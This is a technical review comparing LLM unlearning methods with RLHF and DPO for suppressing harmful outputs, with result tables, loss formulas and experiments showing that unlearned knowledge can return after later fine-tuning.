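The paper reports only the rates. The brackets in the table show 95% confidence intervals, calculated here from the rates and the number of prompts using Wilson's method. The diversity column covers replies to the forget set, and the last two columns cover answers to ordinary questions.

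| Training | Harmful, forget set | Harmful, unseen prompts | Diversity | Utility reward | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47% (40–54) | 53% (46–60) | 0.787 | -3.599 | -0.778 |
| Supervised fine-tuning alone | 34% (28–41) | 38% (32–45) | 0.801 | -2.916 | -0.639 |
| Full RLHF | 4% (2.0–7.7) | 7.5% (4.6–12.0) | 0.868 | -3.212 | -0.834 |
| Gradient ascent | 1% (0.3–3.6) | 3% (1.4–6.4) | 0.118 | -3.838 | -1.034 |
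| Ascent and mismatch | 6% (3.5–10.2) | 7% (4.2–11.4) | 0.832 | -2.982 | -0.943 |

Supervised fine-tuning alone reduced the harmful rate no more than training on fiction did, so most of RLHF's improvement came from the reward model and PPO.

Gradient ascent without mismatch produced fewer harmful replies than RLHF, with 2 against 8 on the forget set and 6 against 15 on unseen prompts. If the two models had the same underlying rate, gaps at least this large would arise by chance about 10% and 7% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). Neither result is convincing alone, but together they amount to 8 harmful replies in 400 against 23 in 400, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. Gradient ascent without mismatch therefore probably beat this RLHF model on harmful replies. The full method, with mismatch, produced 12 and 14 harmful replies, which is indistinguishable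 from RLHF.

These calculations account only for the choice of prompts. The table has one trained model per method, and another RLHF run with different settings could have produced a model with a higher or lower rate.

### What "better alignment" measures

The claim of better alignment is based only on the harmful rate. A program that returned a blank for every prompt would have a harmful rate of 0%, lower than any model in the table. The gradient ascent model nearly did this on harmful prompts, so its diversity was 0.118, compared with 0.868 for RLHF.

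The model with mismatch compares better with RLHF, because it also came close on diversity and had a slightly higher utility reward. But its replies to harmful prompts were often irrelevant, like the remark about the size of the solar system. An irrelevant sentence can score as high on diversity as a tactful refusal. Yao and colleagues used the reward model only on ordinary questions, so the table doesn't measure the quality of replies to harmful prompts.

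The moderation model may also be biased towards blank replies. It was trained on the same dataset that both methods used, but it could wrongly flag a harmless answer that mentions a crime. If it flagged 3% of such answers and never flagged a blank, a model that politely declined all 200 prompts would score 3%, while a model that wrote nothing would score 0%. An error of this size would explain most of the gap between RLHF and gradient ascent. The two models had only 31 flagged replies between them, so a person could check them all in under an hour.

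On ordinary questions, RLHF's reward was 0.626 higher than gradient ascent's. If the reward model follows the Bradley-Terry formula, people would prefer the RLHF answer about 65% of the time. Mismatch scored 0.23 higher than RLHF, but it was trained partly on answers from TruthfulQA, the source of the test questions.

The RLHF model's answers also stayed closer to the original model's than either unlearned model's answers did. This is surprising because one of the goals of unlearning is to stay close to the original model, and the KL loss used in unlearning trains for this on TruthfulQA questions, whereas RLHF is supposed to improve the answers. The differences in similarity are modest and have no error estimates, but they do not support the idea that unlearning changes ordinary behaviour less than RLHF does.

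### How bad a harmful reply has to be

Yao and colleagues defend the comparison by pointing out that RLHF also had positive examples, which put unlearning at a disadvantage. They add that their goal was to stop harmful output, not to produce helpful output.

RLHF had more information, but its positive examples teach a model to write useful replies, and the harmful rate doesn't measure usefulness. A model that tries to answer risks giving a harmful reply, so it can score worse than a model that says nothing. The extra information is therefore less of an advantage on this measure than it seems.

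The second point depends on how much worse a harmful reply is than a useful reply is good. Count a useful reply as 1, a blank as 0 and a harmful reply as $-d$. If all of RLHF's harmless replies were useful, the average values on unseen prompts would be

$$\text{RLHF: } 0.925 - 0.075d \qquad \text{Gradient ascent: } -0.03d$$

Gradient ascent is then better if $d$ is greater than $0.925/0.045$, or about 21. If only half of RLHF's harmless replies were useful, the threshold would be about 10. The harm from instructions for making a weapon could easily be that many times the benefit of a good refusal, but the harm from a rude joke probably isn't. The test prompts vary widely and include some harmless questions, so a single value of $d$ can't represent them all.

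For the model with mismatch, the harmful rates differ by only half a percentage point, which raises the threshold to 185. The threshold therefore depends on a single reply out of 200.

A developer who would rather give no reply than a harmful one could also run the moderation model on each of the RLHF model's replies and blank out whatever it flags. By the measure used here, that system would have a harmful rate of 0% and would keep every reply the moderation model accepts. It would have to run a second model whenever someone used it, which unlearning avoids. Training the model to give a fixed refusal is another option, and it gave the same harmful rates as gradient ascent alone.

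### Using the model's own answers as positive examples

Unlearning doesn't teach a model good replies because the negative examples don't contain any. *Negating Negatives* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2024) tries to solve this without human-chosen positive examples. Its method, distributional dispreference optimization (D2O), compares answers that people labelled as bad with answers that the model writes itself.

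Another reason they avoided human-chosen answers is that people often choose between two poor ones. In the preference data they examined, the preferred answers were only slightly less harmful than the rejected ones, and some were toxic. DPO makes these toxic answers more likely because it treats them as good.

For each prompt, D2O uses one bad answer and $K$ answers from the model. Write $u$ for how far an answer's log-probability has risen relative to a reference model, with $u_1, \dots, u_K$ for the model's own answers and $u_l$ for the bad one. The loss is

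$$L_{\mathrm{D2O}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta\, \bar u - \alpha\, u_l)\big]$$

where $\bar u$ is the average of $u_1, \dots, u_K$. In principle, the reference for the model's own answers is a more harmful model and the reference for the bad answer a more helpful one, but in the experiments both were the original model. The loss falls when the model's own answers become more likely relative to the original model and the bad answer becomes less likely. Without the first term, it is essentially the NPO loss.

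DPO could use the same data by comparing each of the model's answers with the bad one separately. D2O first averages over the model's answers and then makes a single comparison. In the experiments, $K = 11$ and $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$, so each of the model's answers has a coefficient of about 0.009, compared with 0.1 for the bad answer, and one harmful answer among the eleven has little effect.

#### Results on Alpaca

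Duan and colleagues trained Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that already follows instructions, on about 14,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. Two reward models scored harmfulness and helpfulness, and GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with those of the original Alpaca.

| Training | Source of better answers | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Wins against Alpaca | MMLU |
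|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Alpaca | | 1.36 | -11.86 | | 38.6 |
| Gradient ascent | None | 1.21 | -12.01 | 20.1% | 38.6 |
| DPO | Human choices | -1.02 | -13.39 | 32.4% | 38.6 |
| DPO | The model's own answers | -2.97 | -11.88 | 52.4% | 38.6 |
| D2O | The model's own answers | -4.27 | -13.17 | 61.8% | 38.7 |

D2O reduced harmfulness the most. In a blind test on 200 prompts, two people also rated its answers as less harmful than those of Alpaca and of DPO trained on the full dataset, which has about 23 times as many human labels. They rated D2O about as helpful as this DPO model.

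The gradient ascent result is a weak test of unlearning. Duan and colleagues attribute it to catastrophic unlearning, but the model's scores are all close to those of the original model, which suggests that training barely changed it. The low win rate is consistent with this because ties don't count as wins. Another model in the study won only 21.8% of its comparisons, yet GPT-4 judged 80.2% of its answers to be at least as good as Alpaca's. In the experiments of Yao and colleagues, by contrast, gradient ascent ran long enough to nearly eliminate harmful replies.

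#### Did the model stay helpful?

D2O's helpfulness score fell from -11.86 to -13.17, so it did not fully preserve helpfulness, although MMLU was unchanged. Some of this drop may be desirable, since the test prompts include harmful requests and a refusal is less helpful to the person asking. DPO with the model's own answers gives better evidence that a model can stay helpful without human positive examples, because it reduced harmfulness by more than four points and barely changed helpfulness.

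Both methods depend on the model being able to write better answers than the ones in the forget set. To get these, Duan and colleagues added instructions to the prompts, including ones to behave morally. Without the instructions, D2O's harmfulness score was 1.09, barely lower than the original 1.36. Using no self-written answers gave a better score, -0.91, probably because training without the instructions reinforced the model's own harmful answers. The instructions therefore supply the information that human positive examples would otherwise provide. Alpaca could use them because it had already learned to follow instructions, unlike the text-completion models that Yao and colleagues used.

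A further experiment separates the effects of negative and positive examples. Duan and colleagues added high-quality answers selected by GPT-4o to the training data for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. The harmfulness score hardly changed, from -15.13 to -15.35, while the helpfulness score rose from -2.16 to 0.78. The negative examples had already removed most of the harm that the scorer could detect, and the better positive examples mainly improved helpfulness.

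D2O loses part of the saving in computation because the model has to write 11 answers for every prompt. Using fewer answers made the model less helpful. To save time, the team generated most of the answers before training, which had little effect on the results.

### Unlearning inside RLHF

Unlearning and preference training have since become more closely related. Yang and colleagues treat unlearning as preference optimization with only the worse answer available. Unlearning can also serve as a repair step within RLHF.

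Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, start with a model that still gives some bad answers after RLHF. They assume that misleading preference data caused these answers, for example because a labeller chose the wrong one, and they try to undo its influence:

1. The model answers 500 prompts held back from training. A reward model scores the answers, and those below a threshold chosen by human evaluation count as bad.
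2. For each bad answer, a program searches the preference data for the comparisons that probably led the RLHF reward model to score it highly. It represents each comparison by the difference between the reward model's internal features for the better and the worse answer. It then collects the nearest comparisons until a weighted average of them matches the bad answer's features, or comes as close as the data allows.
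3. Gradient ascent raises the reward model's loss on these comparisons, so that they count for less.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the language model with the corrected reward model.

The unlearning acts on the reward model because the data to remove consists of comparisons between two answers, whereas the language model writes one answer at a time. The last step maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_u}\big[r_u(x, y)\big] - \bar\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_s}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

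where $D_u$ contains the prompts with bad answers, $D_s$ those with satisfactory ones, $r_u$ is the corrected reward and $\pi_0$ the model after the first round of RLHF. As in the method of Yao and colleagues, the KL penalty applies only to prompts on which the model should not change. Unlike that method, the objective also favours good answers to the other prompts, so the model has no reason to fall silent.

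On OPT-1.3B, GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answers to those of the supervised model on 68.0% of test prompts. After the repair, the figure was 78.5%. The PPO model in this comparison had no further training, so some of the gain may come from the additional reinforcement learning rather than the unlearning. A control trained for the same time with the uncorrected reward model would separate the two effects.

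The repair may also have made some good answers worse. GPT-4 preferred the repaired model to the PPO model on 79.1% of the prompts that had produced bad answers, but on only 70.8% of all 500 prompts. Liu and colleagues take the lower overall figure as a sign of minor damage to answers that were already satisfactory, but those answers may just have improved less.

### Reinforcement learning as a way to unlearn

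Developers can also use reinforcement learning to make a model unlearn. Because it scores complete answers, they can reward a readable refusal and give nonsense no credit. Pang and colleagues compared several unlearning methods, of which only RULE and ReRULE use reinforcement learning. They tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, already trained to follow instructions, on RWKU, a benchmark that measures how well models forget real celebrities. The naturalness score combines the readability, helpfulness and truthfulness of replies about the people to be forgotten.

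| Method | Remaining knowledge (lower is better) | Naturalness | Knowledge of related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76.9 | 70.6 | 87.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 40.7 | 79.8 |
| NPO with KL term | 45.4 | 72.8 | 77.6 |
| RULE | 27.7 | 89.1 | 73.7 |
| ReRULE | 24.2 | 82.1 | 74.1 |

RULE forgot more than gradient ascent and gave much better replies, but its related knowledge fell by 14 points, compared with 8 for gradient ascent. *RULE* (2025) emphasises that the method needs only 12% of the forget data and 8% of the data on related subjects. The refusals also carry over to unseen questions. However, RULE begins by training on written refusals, so it no longer relies only on negative examples.

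A reward can also avoid fixed refusals. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, train a classifier to recognise whose data an answer resembles. They then use PPO to reward answers that the classifier doesn't trace to the data being removed. One of their examples shows why this objective can favour coherent text. They scored three answers to a question about an invented author, first by their log-likelihood under the original model and then with the classifier:

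| Source of the answer | Log-likelihood | Classifier score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | -0.007 | 0.9998 |
| Model retrained without the author | -0.998 | 0.006 |
| Collapsed model ("keen keen keen") | -1.501 | 0.282 |

The classifier scores the retrained model's coherent answer higher than the nonsense, whereas an objective that only lowers the log-likelihood would do the opposite. The coherent answer still includes an invented book title, so the reward discourages gibberish but does not ensure that answers are true.

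The reward also has to show the model when it is getting closer to the goal. PURGE, another method from 2026, gives an answer 1 if it contains no forbidden words and 0 otherwise. It trains with GRPO, so if one answer to a prompt contains a single forbidden word and another contains six, both score 0 and the model learns nothing from the difference. Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested graded rewards instead, such as

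$$r(y) = e^{-m/\tau}$$

where $m$ is the number of forbidden words and $\tau$ sets how quickly the reward falls. With $\tau = 0.5$, one forbidden word gives a reward of 0.135 and six give almost zero.

The best reward weighted each term by how closely it was related to the person to be forgotten. On Phi-3-mini, this reward produced about as much forgetting after 500 steps as the all-or-nothing reward did after 1,500. The final results were closer, and they varied much more among the 20 people tested than between the two rewards.

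An empty answer contains no forbidden words, so all of these word-counting rewards give it the maximum score, just as it was judged harmless in the comparison with RLHF. The KL penalty in GRPO discourages the model from giving empty answers, but the reward does not. RULE avoids this weakness on questions about the forgotten person by requiring an actual refusal.

### Do AI companies combine the two?

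Some evidence suggests that large AI companies regard unlearning as a practical safety measure, but there is little evidence of how they use it. In *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, lists "targeted unlearning of specific knowledge after training" and filtering the training data as examples of a common type of safety measure. These measures are meant to prevent a model from having knowledge or abilities that could enable harm.

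Yao and colleagues proposed unlearning as a way to stop harmful replies without the expense of RLHF. A company that has already trained a model to refuse dangerous requests might use it for a different purpose, to remove the dangerous knowledge as well. The Frontier Model Forum's list does not show that any particular company has done this to a released model. Companies keep many details of their training secret, so a lack of announcements would be weak evidence that they don't use unlearning.

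The distinction between unlearning and RLHF matters less for a company that uses DPO, since every DPO update already makes a bad answer less likely, as unlearning does. DPO also pairs each bad answer with a better one.

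## When unlearning works well

Yao and colleagues learned how to run unlearning mostly by trial and error on one small model, OPT-1.3B. They give advice on how long to train, which normal data to use and how to set the weights. In later experiments, results also depended on how clearly the unwanted prompts differed from the wanted ones, and on which negative examples the developer picked.

### Training for long enough

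In the trial run with gradient ascent alone, the loss on the harmful answers passed 60 after about 200 batches, but harmful replies continued until about 1,000. Yao and colleagues therefore recommend that, once the loss is abnormally high, unlearning continue for three to five times as many batches as it took to reach that level. They found that the loss on held-out harmful answers was no better a guide to when to stop. Image classifiers don't have this problem because they can output only a few labels.

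The rule comes from one model and one task. All 18 unlearning runs in the main experiments then stopped at 1,000 batches, although a batch contained one negative example for OPT-2.7B and two for the other models, and the highest learning rate was a hundred times the lowest. With AdamW, a tenth of the learning rate moves the parameters roughly a tenth as far per batch, so the amount of unlearning in 1,000 batches varies with the learning rate. A developer with another model can start reading the model's replies at 1,000 batches.

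A developer who has a reward model can use a more relevant signal to decide when to stop unlearning. Feng and colleagues unlearn in rounds and stop after ten, or sooner if their objective, which is mainly the expected reward, improves by no more than 0.01.

### Normal data in the same format

Yao and colleagues advise using the same format for the normal data and the forget set, whether that is questions and answers, book text, chat or multiple choice, so that the model does not react to format alone. They report observing this effect but give no figures. The normal prompts should still come from a different subject area, so ideally the normal data differs from the forget set only in what the developer wants to remove.

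That is hard to achieve, as the question style in HaluEval and the lower-case text in BookCorpus showed. A developer could check by training a simple classifier to separate the two sets using only length, punctuation and capital letters. If the classifier succeeds, the language model could use the same shortcut.

### Settings that fit the model

The table shows the weight that Yao and colleagues gave to gradient ascent in each run. They gave the mismatch loss a weight of 1 whenever they used it, and the KL loss a weight of 1, except for hallucinations, where it was 0.5.

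| Model and variant | Harmful answers | Copyrighted text | Hallucinations | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, ascent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00002 |
| OPT-1.3B, ascent and mismatch | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.000002 |
| OPT-2.7B, ascent | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.000002 |
| OPT-2.7B, ascent and mismatch | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.000002 |
| Llama 2, ascent | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0002 |
| Llama 2, ascent and mismatch | 2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0002 |

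With ascent alone, the settings changed more between models than between tasks. OPT-2.7B belongs to the same family as OPT-1.3B, but its ascent weight was a fifth as large and its learning rate a tenth. A developer who has found good settings for one task can probably start from them for the next task on the same model, but not on another model. (Llama 2's high learning rate is partly due to LoRA, which usually needs a higher one.)

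The experimenters chose these settings, so they don't show how others would have performed. Feng and colleagues' learning rates are better evidence that small changes matter, since one of them is given to three significant figures, as 0.0000538. For gradient ascent with their selection method, moving from a safety dataset to a general one meant more than tripling the learning rate for Llama 2 but cutting it by about a third for Llama 3. Neither set of experiments provides a way to predict the right value, so a developer has to search for it.

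### Knowing which training samples are responsible

Yao and colleagues claim that unlearning is especially effective when developers know which training samples cause the bad behaviour, because removing the influence of those samples directly is more efficient than countering it with good examples. When they elaborate on this in the preprint, though, they argue instead that a developer with few resources should stop bad outputs first.

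None of their experiments tests the claim. A test would plant a behaviour in a model with known samples, then compare unlearning those samples with unlearning the same number of other negative examples. The copyright experiment comes closest, as the only one of the three in which the forget set was certainly in the training data. Its leak rate fell to 0% or 1%, but the harmful rate in another experiment fell almost as far without any knowledge of the cause. The leak rate also fell just as far on passages of the novel that were in the training data but not in the forget set, so unlearning the exact passage was unnecessary, at least by that crude measure.

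Experiments by Feng and colleagues give reason to doubt that removing known samples is enough. For their safety tests, they first fine-tuned chat models on a mixture of good and bad answers, about 65% of them bad, so they knew exactly which bad answers the models had learned. They then marked 65% of the bad answers for removal. Retraining without those answers, the traditional standard for perfect unlearning, lowered the rate of harmful answers, by one measure, from 83.7% to 60.2% for Llama 2 and from 84.8% to 74.0% for Llama 3. The bad answers left in the data were apparently enough to maintain most of the behaviour.

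### Near-copies of what the model should forget

A developer who has identified one training sample responsible for an undesirable behaviour may also miss its paraphrases. To study this, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, took questions and answers from PKU-SafeRLHF as targets for unlearning and added 50 paraphrases of each. One group of paraphrases was about sabotaging a vehicle's brakes. The researchers fine-tuned small language models on these texts, had each model unlearn a target, and measured how much its answers overlapped with the training answers.

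The experiments covered eight unlearning methods, including versions of gradient ascent and NPO. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, seven of them left the answers to the variants closer to the training answers than they had been before fine-tuning. The eighth removed more, but the model could then no longer answer such questions properly. Almost every method also removed the target itself less completely when its variants were in the training data.

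Xu and colleagues explain this with mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. For a target $x_i$, a variant $x_j$ and a model $M$,

$$I(x_j; M) = I(x_j; M \mid x_i) + I(x_i; x_j; M)$$

The last term is the information about the model that the two samples share. If it is positive, the variant contains some of the target's influence, which remains when a developer removes only the target. The proof assumes the term is positive for similar samples, which is plausible for paraphrases, though the term can be negative in general.

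Whether this counts as a failure depends on the goal. Xu and colleagues say that unlearning should remove all of a sample's influence, and they find that even retraining from scratch doesn't do this in their image experiments. The usual standard is that an unlearned model should match one retrained without the target. A model retrained on 50 paraphrases of the target should still know the answer, so an unlearned model that knows it meets that standard. The distinction is of little use to someone trying to stop harmful advice, because the model still gives the advice.

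Testing one unlearned target against 50 variants is also much harder than the task developers normally face. Yao and colleagues unlearned up to 2,000 negative examples in a run, and Zhang and colleagues reduced harmful answers to new requests after unlearning only 100. Developers would therefore do better to include many phrasings of each bad request in the forget set. Xu and colleagues also report consistent improvement from adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the target during unlearning, so that the update also covers texts close to it.

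### Ordinary prompts that resemble bad ones

Spreading the update to similar texts helps only when those texts are also unwanted. Added noise could just as easily spread the unlearning to a harmless question that resembles a harmful one.

The printed samples from the harmfulness experiment include two of the refusals on normal prompts that Yao and colleagues warn of. After ascent and mismatch, OPT-1.3B replied "I can't assist it." when asked who lives at 4 Privet Drive in real life. OPT-2.7B gave the same reply when asked where people drink less coffee than in Mexico. Since this stock sentence replaces nonsensical output in the samples, the models had failed to answer rather than learned to decline.

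Unlearning may have worsened the answer to the coffee question because the harmful prompts include other comparisons between countries, such as which one has the "dumbest population". But OPT-2.7B still wrote a reply when asked which country is superior to the rest, so the resemblance can't be the whole explanation.

The samples contain 19 different pairings of a model with an ordinary question. Mismatch led to a stock refusal in two of them, and ascent alone led to none. If the samples were random, the true rate with mismatch could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Yao and colleagues tested 200 normal prompts on each model and could have counted such failures, but report only average scores, which a few blank replies barely change.

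Other experiments differ on how well a model retains knowledge similar to what it unlearns. In the MUSE experiments, gradient ascent with a KL term cut the model's score by almost half on wiki questions about the same characters as the books it had to forget. The models of Zhang and colleagues, however, still answered at least 97% of harmless questions close to the harmful requests they had unlearned. This may be because overlapping answers are more of a problem than similar subjects. The wiki and the novels contain many of the same facts, whereas a harmless question about cash machines needs different information from a request to rob one.

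### Choosing the negative examples

Even a clearly separate set of bad answers can contain examples that are not worth unlearning. Feng and colleagues derive a formula for the effect of each one. Let $J(\theta)$ be the expected reward of the model's answers, $\theta^*$ the original parameters and $L_F(x; \theta)$ the log-probability of a bad answer $x$. Unlearning $x$ with weight $\omega$ means finding the parameters that minimise

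$$\omega L_F(x; \theta) + \lambda \|\theta - \theta^*\|^2$$

The first term lowers the probability of the bad answer, as gradient ascent does, and the second keeps the parameters close to where they started. At the minimum the slope is zero:

$$\omega \nabla L_F(x; \theta) + 2\lambda(\theta - \theta^*) = 0$$

For a small $\omega$ the parameters hardly move, so $\theta - \theta^* \approx -\frac{\omega}{2\lambda} \nabla L_F(x; \theta^*)$. Multiplying this change by the slope of the reward, with $\lambda = 1$, gives the formula:

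$$\Delta J \approx -\frac{\omega}{2}\, \nabla J(\theta^*) \cdot \nabla L_F(x; \theta^*)$$

Unlearning an answer raises the reward if making that answer more likely would lower it. Suppose a model has two parameters and the reward's gradient is $(2, -1)$. A bad answer with gradient $(-1, 1)$ has a dot product of $-3$ with the reward's gradient, so unlearning it with a weight of 0.1 raises the expected reward by 0.15. Another bad answer with gradient $(1, 1)$ has a dot product of 1, so unlearning it lowers the reward by 0.05.

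#### Why some groups made alignment worse

Both cases occurred in the test on 150 groups of negative examples. Feng and colleagues grouped the examples because a single one hardly changes the model.

They traced the difference to individual tokens. They scored each token of the bad answers with a reward model and counted those below the dataset's average as low-reward. On the safety dataset, unlearning mostly helped when more than 60% of a group's tokens were low-reward and mostly hurt when fewer were. This fits how gradient ascent works, since it makes every token of a bad answer less likely, including the acceptable ones. However, the analysis uses reward scores both to classify the tokens and to measure alignment, so some agreement between the two is expected.

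#### Does the mathematics suit gradient ascent?

For this formula, Feng and colleagues assume that the Hessian of $L_F$, the matrix of its second derivatives, is positive semidefinite, which means that $L_F$ never curves downwards in any direction.

A log-probability does not generally curve upwards. Take a token with only two possible values, and let $z$ be the score of the bad one minus the score of the other. The log-probability of the bad token is $\log \sigma(z)$, and its second derivative is $-p(1-p)$, where $p = \sigma(z)$. This is $-0.25$ when $p$ is one half and never rises above zero. The ordinary training loss has the opposite sign, so it curves upwards in the scores, but gradient ascent reverses it. In a deep network the scores also depend on the parameters in complicated ways, so the full Hessian can curve upwards in some directions and downwards in others.

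The formula still holds because its derivation takes the slope at $\omega = 0$, where the Hessian of $L_F$ has zero weight and only the distance penalty's upward curvature remains. The assumption matters for larger weights, including the $\omega = 1$ used in the test on 150 groups. To guarantee a single best solution there, the penalty's curvature of $2\lambda$ has to exceed $\omega$ times the largest downward curvature of $L_F$. Otherwise, the problem may have no minimum, and training could keep moving away from the original model, as it does in a collapse.

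In practice, the algorithm replaces each example's Hessian with the identity matrix. This assumption is no more realistic, but it multiplies every candidate's estimated gain by the same factor, so it doesn't affect their order. The ranking then depends on how much each example's gradient opposes the reward's gradient.

#### Selecting and weighting

The method, Unlearning to Align (U2A), uses that ranking in a loop:

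1. It estimates the gain from unlearning each negative example, selects the best 1,000 to 2,000 or so, and gives them equal weights.
2. It unlearns them with those weights.
3. It estimates the gains again with the updated model and adds the best of the remaining examples.
4. It adjusts the weights, multiplying each by $e^{-\eta s_i}$ and rescaling them to add up to 1. Here $s_i$ is the slope of the objective in that weight, so examples that help alignment gain weight.
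5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the objective stops improving.

The objective also has a penalty of $\beta \sum_i \sqrt{\omega_i}$, which is meant to keep the number of selected examples small. The slope of a square root is infinite at zero, so applying this penalty literally would rule out every example not yet selected. A working program has to leave the penalty out of the ranking.

The table shows the rate of harmful answers on the safety dataset and the average reward for Llama 3 on UltraFeedback, a general helpfulness dataset. "Before unlearning" means after the fine-tuning on good and bad answers.

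| Training | Llama 2, harmful | Llama 3, harmful | Llama 3, reward for helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.7% | 84.8% | -5.00 |
| Retrained without the marked answers | 60.2% | 74.0% | -3.32 |
| Gradient ascent on all of them | 79.2% | 82.9% | -4.76 |
| Gradient ascent with U2A | 11.2% | 16.2% | 1.11 |
| NPO on all of them | 84.0% | 86.0% | -4.62 |
| NPO with U2A | 83.1% | 69.8% | -0.25 |
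| PPO | 0.0% | 3.1% | -1.30 |
| DPO | 0.0% | 0.0% | -0.28 |

Selecting which examples to unlearn appears to help gradient ascent greatly, but part of the gain probably comes from tuning. Feng and colleagues adjusted U2A's learning rate for each model and dataset but kept the original papers' settings for the plain methods. Plain gradient ascent hardly changed these models, although it nearly eliminated harmful replies in Yao and colleagues' experiments. A fairer test compared the highest-ranked examples with an equal number of random ones, using the same weighted unlearning for both. On Llama 3 and UltraFeedback, the highest-ranked examples gave a higher reward at every size of forget set.

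U2A did not match DPO at stopping harmful answers. On UltraFeedback, it reached a higher reward than DPO with Llama 3 but a lower one with Llama 2 (-7.15 against -6.73). It used 27,351 negative examples from that dataset, compared with 12,227 pairs for DPO, and one pass with Llama 3 took 270 minutes, compared with 156 for DPO. The win rates are also inconclusive, since U2A's was 24.8% with Llama 3, while DPO's appears as 25.3% in one table and 29.3% in another.

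Feng and colleagues also gave U2A good answers to learn from, 60% as many as DPO and PPO had. This raised its reward with Llama 3 from 1.11 to 2.35 and its win rate from 24.8% to 30.5%. They conclude that a model needs to learn what to write as well as what to avoid.

### Choosing between unlearning and RLHF

The choice between unlearning and RLHF depends mainly on what the developer wants the model to do instead of giving the bad answer, and on what data is available.

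| Condition | Method it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The priority is to stop one kind of output, and a blank or fixed refusal will do | Unlearning | Negative examples are enough for this |
| Bad prompts differ from ordinary ones in content, and the answers share few facts | Unlearning | The update is less likely to damage ordinary answers |
| The developer has varied bad outputs but no better answers and no way to get them | Unlearning | RLHF needs at least a comparison between answers |
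| Users need a good answer to the same prompt | RLHF | Negative examples don't show what a good answer looks like |
| The right answer depends on who is asking and why | RLHF | People can compare answers in context, while unlearning may suppress all of them |
| The developer already has pairs of better and worse answers | RLHF or DPO | DPO stopped more harmful answers than U2A in the tests of Feng and colleagues |
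| A few recognisable faults remain after RLHF | Both | Unlearning can target the faults while a KL penalty protects other answers |
| Bad answers are plentiful and good ones scarce | Both | Even a small share of good answers improved U2A |

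## Whether the behaviour is removed or only suppressed

When a model stops giving harmful answers after unlearning, three explanations are possible, and reading its replies isn't enough to distinguish them. The model may still be able to write the answers but be unlikely to do so, which is suppression. It may have lost the ability it needs to write them. Or it may have become the model it would have been if it had never been trained on the unwanted data.

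Removing the influence of training data is different from removing an ability. A model retrained without one chemistry textbook may still have learned the same chemistry from other books. If gradient ascent damages a model until it produces only gibberish, the model loses that ability along with every other one, but it doesn't resemble a retrained model. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) makes a similar distinction between removing the influence of data, the traditional aim in privacy and copyright work, and removing undesirable capabilities.

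Yao and colleagues (2023) define success by the model's outputs, not by whether it matches a retrained model. Their harmful, leak and hallucination rates also score outputs, so the paper both aims for suppression and measures it. *K-Bench* (2026) finds that later methods that change a model's parameters also rely on outputs, treating answers to held-out questions as sufficient evidence of what knowledge remains.

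### Later training on harmless data

Developers often fine-tune a model again after unlearning, to adapt it to a new task. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested whether unlearning with the method of Yao and colleagues survives this. They used Wikipedia articles to make two chat models, Zephyr (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion), unlearn biology. They kept gradient ascent and the KL term but left out random mismatch, because the articles weren't questions and answers. Then they fine-tuned the models for 1,000 steps on OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to multiple-choice questions on biology and medicine, with RMU for comparison.

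| Model and method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After training on web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, ascent with KL term | 64.6% | 7.4% | 64.7% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 64.6% | 9.7% | 59.9% |
| Llama 3, ascent with KL term | 69.6% | 11.7% | 71.3% |
| Llama 3, RMU | 69.6% | 13.6% | 69.5% |

In most cases, 100 training steps were enough. Web pages contain some biology, but so little training could hardly teach a model the subject from scratch.

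The scores directly after unlearning already pointed to suppression. Each question has four choices, so a model that had forgotten its biology and guessed would score about 25%, not 7.4%. Zephyr scored less because it answered only about 16% of the questions, and it got 47% of those right. (They may have been the easier ones.)

Some of the recovery probably came from repairing general damage to the model. Unlearning had raised Zephyr's perplexity on web pages from 7.9 to about two billion, so further training on such pages also restored its ability to model ordinary English. That would explain why the scores recovered so quickly, but the knowledge of biology must still have been in the parameters. The experiment tested knowledge of a subject and did not measure how soon a model would start giving harmful advice again.

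Objectives that avoid collapse have the same weakness. In *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied NPO and RMU to Zephyr to remove the knowledge of dual-use biology that the WMDP questions test. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics or on news articles. As the models got better at the new task, the forgotten knowledge returned. RMU had removed more of it than NPO but lost its effect sooner.

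Their remedy adds a penalty to the unlearning loss $\ell_u$:

$$\ell_u(\theta) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_w\, \ell(w \circ \theta; D)\big|_{w=1} \right\|^2$$

$D$ is a fine-tuning dataset, such as the mathematics problems, and $w$ is a single number, fixed at 1, that scales the model's output. The gradient measures how much the loss on $D$ would change if $w$ changed. Keeping it small is meant to make later fine-tuning change the model less. With this penalty, RMU became 23% more robust on average across six fine-tuning tasks, and a penalty using just one dataset also helped with tasks it didn't cover. The forgetting withstands fine-tuning better, but this doesn't establish that the knowledge is gone.

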